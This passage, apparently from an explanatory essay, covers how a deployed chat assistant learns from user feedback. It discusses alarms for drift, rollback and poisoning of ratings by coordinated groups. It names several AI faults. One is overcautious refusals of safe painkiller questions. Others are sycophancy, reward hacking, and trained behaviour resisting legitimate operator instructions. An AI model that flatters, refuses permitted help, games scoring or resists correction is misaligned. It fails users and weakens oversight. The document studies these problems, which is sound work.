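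The system might also have several attractors, states that it tends to settle into. For example, a slightly milder assistant might drive away founders who want criticism, leaving an audience whose feedback makes it milder still, while a slightly franker one might attract the opposite audience. Simulations that all start with the milder assistant would never show the other outcome. One pair of diverging runs demonstrates chaos, and one unexpected end state reveals another attractor, but no number of runs that show neither can rule them out. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the frequency of these problems in real systems as an open empirical question.

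They suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. With a contractive update rule, two slightly different copies that receive the same experience become more alike, so forecasting errors shrink. But the copies could still converge on flattery. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast. In the doubling example, a developer who tolerates a gap of 10% would pause after six updates and measure the assistant again. The buffer could serve as this gate, since feedback can keep arriving while the weights stay fixed. A circuit breaker pauses or rolls back learning when a monitor finds that the system has become unpredictable or is moving towards unstudied states.

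These safeguards depend on what the monitor measures. A monitor trained on users' ratings would predict a steady drift towards praise, so the drift would not trip the circuit breaker.

### Reversing an update

Each form of storage requires a different way to undo an update. A developer can delete a note and recompute any summary that relied on it, provided the records show which summaries did. Qin and colleagues' design helps because it links every derived fact to its evidence.

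An adapter can be removed as long as it is kept separate from the original weights. If W is the original weight matrix and A is the adapter's contribution, the model uses W + A, and switching the adapter off restores W exactly. But if the developer trains adapter B while A is active, B may depend on A, and nobody has trained or tested the combination W + B. Removing an earlier adapter from a stack therefore requires a new test, and possibly retraining every adapter added after it.

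With good records, a developer loses less by returning to the old checkpoint after a merge. Suppose a merged update contained 40 approved lessons and one turns out to have encouraged flattery. The developer can restore the old checkpoint and train again on the other 39, which would be impossible if the system had deleted the original lessons after consolidation. The retrained model will differ from the faulty one in other ways too, so it has to go through the tests again.

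Restoring the weights also does not change the live memories. While the faulty assistant was in use, it may have written notes that describe weak plans as promising, and the restored model would read them in its next conversations. The developer has to find the notes from that period and review or remove them. Complaints from that period need their version labels too, or the next update will target a fault that the restored assistant does not have.

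## What delay costs when the model is wrong

While a complaint waits in a buffer, the fault it describes continues. If the chat assistant refuses 100 safe questions about painkillers a day, a ten-day review leaves another 1,000 unanswered. The fourth premise is that such delays do less harm than the errors they prevent. No published study appears to have measured both harms in a deployed model, so the worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

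### Fifty ratings or two thousand

Suppose a developer is considering a change to the assistant's answers. Users send 200 ratings a day, and 53% of them favour the change. Assume for now that this majority is right.

A developer who acts on each batch of 50 ratings can decide after six hours, but the batch will point the wrong way about a third of the time. A batch of 2,000 points the wrong way only about 0.4% of the time, but takes ten days to collect.

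The larger batch reduces the chance of a wrong update by about 33 percentage points and adds 9.75 days of waiting. The larger batch is worth the wait if a wrong update does more harm than leaving the answers as they are for about 29 days (9.75 / 0.33). A slightly worse tone that the developer can reverse the next morning would not do that much harm, but a loss of honesty that goes unnoticed for months might.

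Now suppose the change makes the assistant more flattering, and the 53% reflects a bias that users share. The small batch then gives the harmful change about a two-thirds chance of approval. Waiting ten days for the large batch postpones the harm but raises that chance to 99.6%.

Even when the majority is right, a fixed wait is a poor rule, because a one-sided result needs far fewer ratings than a close one. The developer could instead count ratings until one side leads by a set number. This is a simple form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain that when observations are independent and there are two known possibilities, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

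The table compares the two batches to a rule that stops when one side leads by 46 ratings. The middle three columns show how often each rule goes against the true majority, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| Share who favour the change | Batch of 50 (6 hours) | Batch of 2,000 (10 days) | Lead of 46 | Average wait for a lead of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 44% | 19% | 14% | 8.4 days |
| 53% | 34% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.8 days |
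| 60% | 8% | Almost never | Almost never | 1.2 days |
| 80% | About 1 in a million | Almost never | Almost never | 9 hours |

With 53% in favour, the lead rule is as accurate as the batch of 2,000 and takes less than half the time on average. But it only identifies the majority preference sooner, so it does not help with a shared bias.

### An alarm that accumulates evidence

Sometimes the developer needs to know whether the assistant has become worse since its release. Researchers call this problem sequential change detection. One standard method is the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

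Suppose 10% of answers to medicine questions normally receive a downvote, and the developer wants to notice if the rate rises to 20%. CUSUM gives each rating a score:

z = log(probability of this rating at the new rate / probability at the old rate)

With natural logarithms, a downvote scores log(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, and an answer without one scores log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. The program keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

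W ← max(0, W + z)

At the old rate, the average score is negative, so the total tends to stay near zero. At the new rate, it rises by an average of D per rating:

D = 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044

D is the KL divergence between the new and old rates, and it is larger when they are further apart. False alarms are at least about e^h ratings apart on average, and the average delay in detecting a real change is about h/D ratings. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that when false alarms are rare, simple rules of this kind come close to the shortest possible worst-case average delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure.

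If the developer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 ratings, h is about 11.5 and the delay is about 260 ratings. At 200 ratings a day, there is one false alarm every 500 days and the delay is 1.3 days. Reducing false alarms to one per million ratings raises h to 13.8 and the delay to about 310 ratings. This tenfold reduction is worth the extra 50 ratings, which take only about six hours to collect.

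Small changes take much longer to detect. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 ratings, a rise from 10% to 40% takes about 37 ratings to detect, whereas a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 21,000, or more than three months. These figures assume the developer has chosen the scores for the right new rate. If the scores were chosen for a rise to 20%, the total tends to fall whenever the actual rate is below about 14.5%, so a rise to 14% could go unnoticed for a long time. Lorden also extended the method to unknown new rates by scoring the data against whichever possible rate fits best.

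An alarm shows only that reactions have changed. When OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, a downvote alarm could well have gone off because the model had improved. A developer should therefore review an alarm before training on the ratings.

CUSUM can also monitor expert judgments. If a pharmacist checks 20 of the assistant's answers a day and the share of bad ones rises from 10% to 20%, CUSUM needs about 260 checks, or 13 days, to detect the change. This is ten times slower than counting downvotes, but it measures whether the answers are bad rather than whether people dislike them. A developer could use downvotes to decide which answers the pharmacist should check first.

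### Ratings that are not independent

The calculations above assume that the ratings are independent, that the developer knows the old and new rates, and that the change is abrupt and lasting. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that the first assumption fails in social networks, where friends and past behaviour influence what people do. A screenshot of one harsh review could lead a whole forum of founders to downvote the assistant.

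Coordinated ratings can make the alarm useless. With h at 11.5, 17 downvotes in a row will set off the alarm, since each adds 0.693, for a total of about 11.8. At a 10% downvote rate, such a run would almost never happen by chance, but 17 people could easily arrange it. Under the stricter threshold, which makes false alarms ten times rarer, they would need only three more people to set it off.

In simulations of Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X rate proposed notes on posts, small groups could change which notes were published. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) added coordinated ratings from new accounts to notes that the existing system had not published. Adding up to five accounts got 2.1% of these notes published, and adding up to 20 got 69.5% published. In a simulation from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), about 20% of raters coordinated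 against helpful notes with a particular bias. The system no longer published any of the targeted notes, but other notes were unaffected, so checking a random sample of those would have found nothing wrong.

Feedback used to train language models has a similar weakness. Hilel and colleagues report measurable effects from only hundreds of feedback examples, even when they are mixed with benign feedback. A developer can limit each account's contribution and check whether unrelated groups of users report the same fault. Checks like this take time, so they are a better reason than random error to hold feedback.

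### When old experience becomes a hindrance

Mixing in old examples can slow a correction even after the developer has decided to make it. Measures such as backward transfer don't capture this delay because they use scores taken after each stage of training. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) instead average a learner's error over the whole time it is learning, so slow adaptation raises the average.

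They compare two learners that perform the same number of training steps. The joint learner trains on data from all the tasks so far, like replay with an unlimited buffer. The independent learner resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on that task. For a given task, the advantage of retaining old experience is:

advantage = (δ_independent − δ_joint) − I

δ is a learner's average extra error while it is still learning, compared with the level it eventually reaches. I, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call instability, is how much worse the joint learner is at the current task once both have finished learning. Old experience often gives the joint learner a head start, but if the tasks conflict, it settles on a compromise between them.

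The extra error from learning happens mostly at the start, so its average shrinks as the task continues, whereas I stays the same. If I is positive, retention eventually does more harm than good. This happens at the critical task duration:

N* = (Δ_independent − Δ_joint) / I

Here Δ is the total extra error from learning, which is N × δ for a task of N steps. Suppose Δ is 300 for the independent learner and 60 for the joint one, and I is 0.02. Then N* is 240 / 0.02, or 12,000 steps. If the conflict between tasks is twice as strong, so that I is 0.04, N* falls to 6,000. If I is zero or negative, the formula gives no point at which retention must become harmful.

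Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the idea on two series of image tasks and one of simulated robot tasks. The scores are averages over the whole learning period.

| Test | Independent learner | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR: ten kinds of image, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| MD5: five unrelated image collections | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| MT10: ten robot tasks, from easy to hard | 51.4% | 27.4% |

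Retention helped when the tasks changed gradually and hurt when they differed sharply. On CLEAR, training four times as long on each task reduced retention's advantage from 21.6 points to about 10, as the formula predicts. But none of these tests showed retention switching from helpful to harmful. On MD5 and MT10 it was already harmful at the shortest duration tested, and on CLEAR it helped at every duration tested.

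In another test, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels of some images, so the same picture could have different correct answers in different tasks. The more labels they reassigned, the less retention helped, at every duration. The assistant's needless refusals create a similar conflict, because the question about painkillers is the same but the developer now wants a different answer. Old refusals of that question would hinder the correction.

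These experiments did not involve language models, and developers do not usually reset an assistant's weights before an update. A more realistic comparison, which Lanzillotta and colleagues leave for future work, would start both learners from the current weights and give old examples to only one. If the current weights gave the learner without old examples a good start, retention would have a smaller advantage and could become a hindrance sooner.

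Lanzillotta and colleagues' measure of average error also suits rare behaviours less well. If one question in 100,000 is a request for a dangerous dose, losing the correct refusal hardly changes the average. They accept that retention is the right standard when memory matters for more than current performance, and the assistant's necessary refusals are such a case.

A developer can also train a model on only some of its past tasks. The same researchers analysed a learner that trains on the most recent W tasks. Training on all past tasks is best in the long run if the tasks stay within fixed limits, while training on the latest task is enough if they move steadily in one direction. If they drift at random, the best window lies in between. In a simulation of random drift, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, and one task when each lasted 1,000 steps. *Continual Evolution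 Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) found a similar trade-off with replay. A moderate amount gave the best balance, and a large amount made simulated robots slower to adapt to later tasks.

The chat assistant's developer should keep different kinds of feedback for different lengths of time. It could favour recent examples for matters of taste, such as tone, and keep examples of necessary refusals indefinitely. If a reviewer finds that an example is wrong, the developer should remove it from the training mix, whatever its age.

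### Correction at two speeds

A developer can also stop a known harm at once and take longer over any lasting change to the model's disposition. OpenAI stopped the harm first with GPT-4o, changing its system prompt and then restoring an earlier version within days of the faulty release. In the medicine case, a temporary instruction to answer routine painkiller questions could stop the refusals. The weights would not change until a candidate update had passed staged review and testing.

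The instruction greatly reduces the harm done by waiting. If it prevents 90% of the needless refusals, ten days of review do as much harm as one day without it. In the batch example, waiting for 2,000 ratings was worthwhile only if a wrong update did more harm than 29 days of the original fault. With the instruction, that threshold falls to about three days.

The arrangement works only if the model follows the instruction. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some trained decisions resist a system-level instruction from a legitimate operator, the business or developer that deploys the model. Fine-tuning with adapters did not reliably reduce this resistance and sometimes increased it. The developer therefore has to test the instruction on the questions the model wrongly refuses and on those it should still refuse.

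Someone also has to decide which complaints describe a known harm. A patient who cannot get safe advice has a good claim, but an angry founder may also describe frankness as harmful. The decision is harder when real emergencies are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 groups of complaints describe a real emergency, and a classifier catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18 real emergencies and 49 false ones, so 73% of the groups it flagged would be mistakes. This may be tolerable if the classifier only alerts a reviewer, but not if it changes the assistant automatically.

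A simple rule that allowed fast changes only when they make the model more cautious would not help with the medicine refusals, where the fault is too much caution. In the *IatroBench* case of a patient running out of alprazolam, declining to help was itself dangerous. It would be better to ask whether an expert can confirm the fault quickly and whether the proposed instruction covers only the confirmed cases. The painkiller instruction could pass, while "be more encouraging to founders" would fail both tests.

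People may also abuse the fast route. An attacker would prefer a route that changes every conversation within an hour, and a company facing a wave of complaints that its model no longer flatters users might call that an emergency. The developer can make abuse harder by requiring evidence other than ratings, recording who approved each instruction, and giving each instruction an expiry date. Without expiry dates, temporary instructions could build up until nobody knew which still mattered or whether they conflicted.

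Rollback also cannot remove an error that every saved checkpoint shares. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, though less so. If the assistant has refused questions about painkillers since its first release, no earlier version will answer them. Even if a version from before the error exists, returning to it may lose a year of useful training. In such cases the developer has to rely on an instruction or new training, and the harm from delay depends on how well the instruction works.

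### Whether rehearsal entrenches mistakes

Delay would do more harm if a wrong value became harder to correct each time the model rehearsed it. A buffer with replay could cause this by including the same mistaken examples in every update. Researchers have studied parts of this problem, but apparently no one has tested it directly in a language model.

Africa and Mani (2026) study a fairly similar case in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to show particular faults, including sycophancy, then retrained each model on its own outputs. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. In one method, the model wrote a draft, tried to improve it and was trained on the result. In another, it was trained on whichever of three answers it was most confident in.

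Across the seven methods that Africa and Mani tested, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in 63%. They suggest that sycophancy persists because it is so uniform. The sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise, but the reward-hacking outputs varied widely.

Rehearsal alone did not have this effect. When models trained on a single answer to each question, with no selection or revision, sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when they trained on their most confident answers and by 7.8 points when they trained on revised drafts. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy. Revision had good results in *Teaching Claude Why*, but there Claude compared its drafts with written principles, whereas these models were only asked to improve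 theirs.

In a comparison of Llama models, this kind of training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. A deployed assistant may therefore be at less risk. Africa and Mani measured how strong the fault became, but not how much training it would take to remove it.

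Methods that protect old weights are another concern. *MEAL* (2025) tested the penalties of elastic weight consolidation on long series of simulated tasks for cooperating agents. Over ten tasks, the standard method performed much like a version that gradually reduces old penalties. Over 100 tasks, the standard method's accumulated penalties increasingly restricted new learning, while the version with fading penalties kept its capacity to learn. The standard method would also have protected any mistakes among the early lessons.

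The stability of models' stances in *Value Drifts* could be a sign of entrenchment, but the later preference data may have contained little that would change those stances. When the researchers built preference data to favour particular values, the same data produced different outcomes under different training algorithms.

A simple calculation with the DPO loss suggests that the amount of past rehearsal may matter less than whether rehearsal continues. Suppose training changes r, the strength of a learned preference, directly and in proportion to the loss gradient. Let one unit of training be the amount that would change r by 1 if the gradient stayed at its maximum size. The gradient shrinks as r grows, so a mistaken preference that starts at r = 0 reaches about 4.6 after 100 units of rehearsal and about 6.9 after 1,000.

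If the developer then trains only on the reversed pair, the push starts near full strength. Bringing r back to 0 takes about 5.6 units after the shorter rehearsal and 7.9 after the longer one, so ten times as much rehearsal makes the correction only about 40% longer. But if the developer keeps replaying the mistaken pair as often as the reversed one, r never falls below 0, however long the training lasts. This is a deduction from the formula, and in a real network, years of rehearsal might also spread the mistake to other subjects, which a correction about painkillers would not reach.

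*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would provide better evidence. The experiment would use human feedback to train an open language model to follow a rule, then reward the model only for completing its task, and count the exposures needed to reverse the disposition. It would also test whether a model that retains its training history is harder to change.

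A developer could run a similar test on three copies of the chat assistant. The first would rehearse the needless refusals in one update, and the other two would rehearse them in 50. The developer would delete the refusals from the third copy's buffer before the correction, then train all three copies on the same pharmacist-approved answers. Comparing how many training steps each copy needed to learn those answers, and how well it answered safe questions about other medicines, would show how much harm came from past rehearsal and how much from the mistakes still in the buffer.
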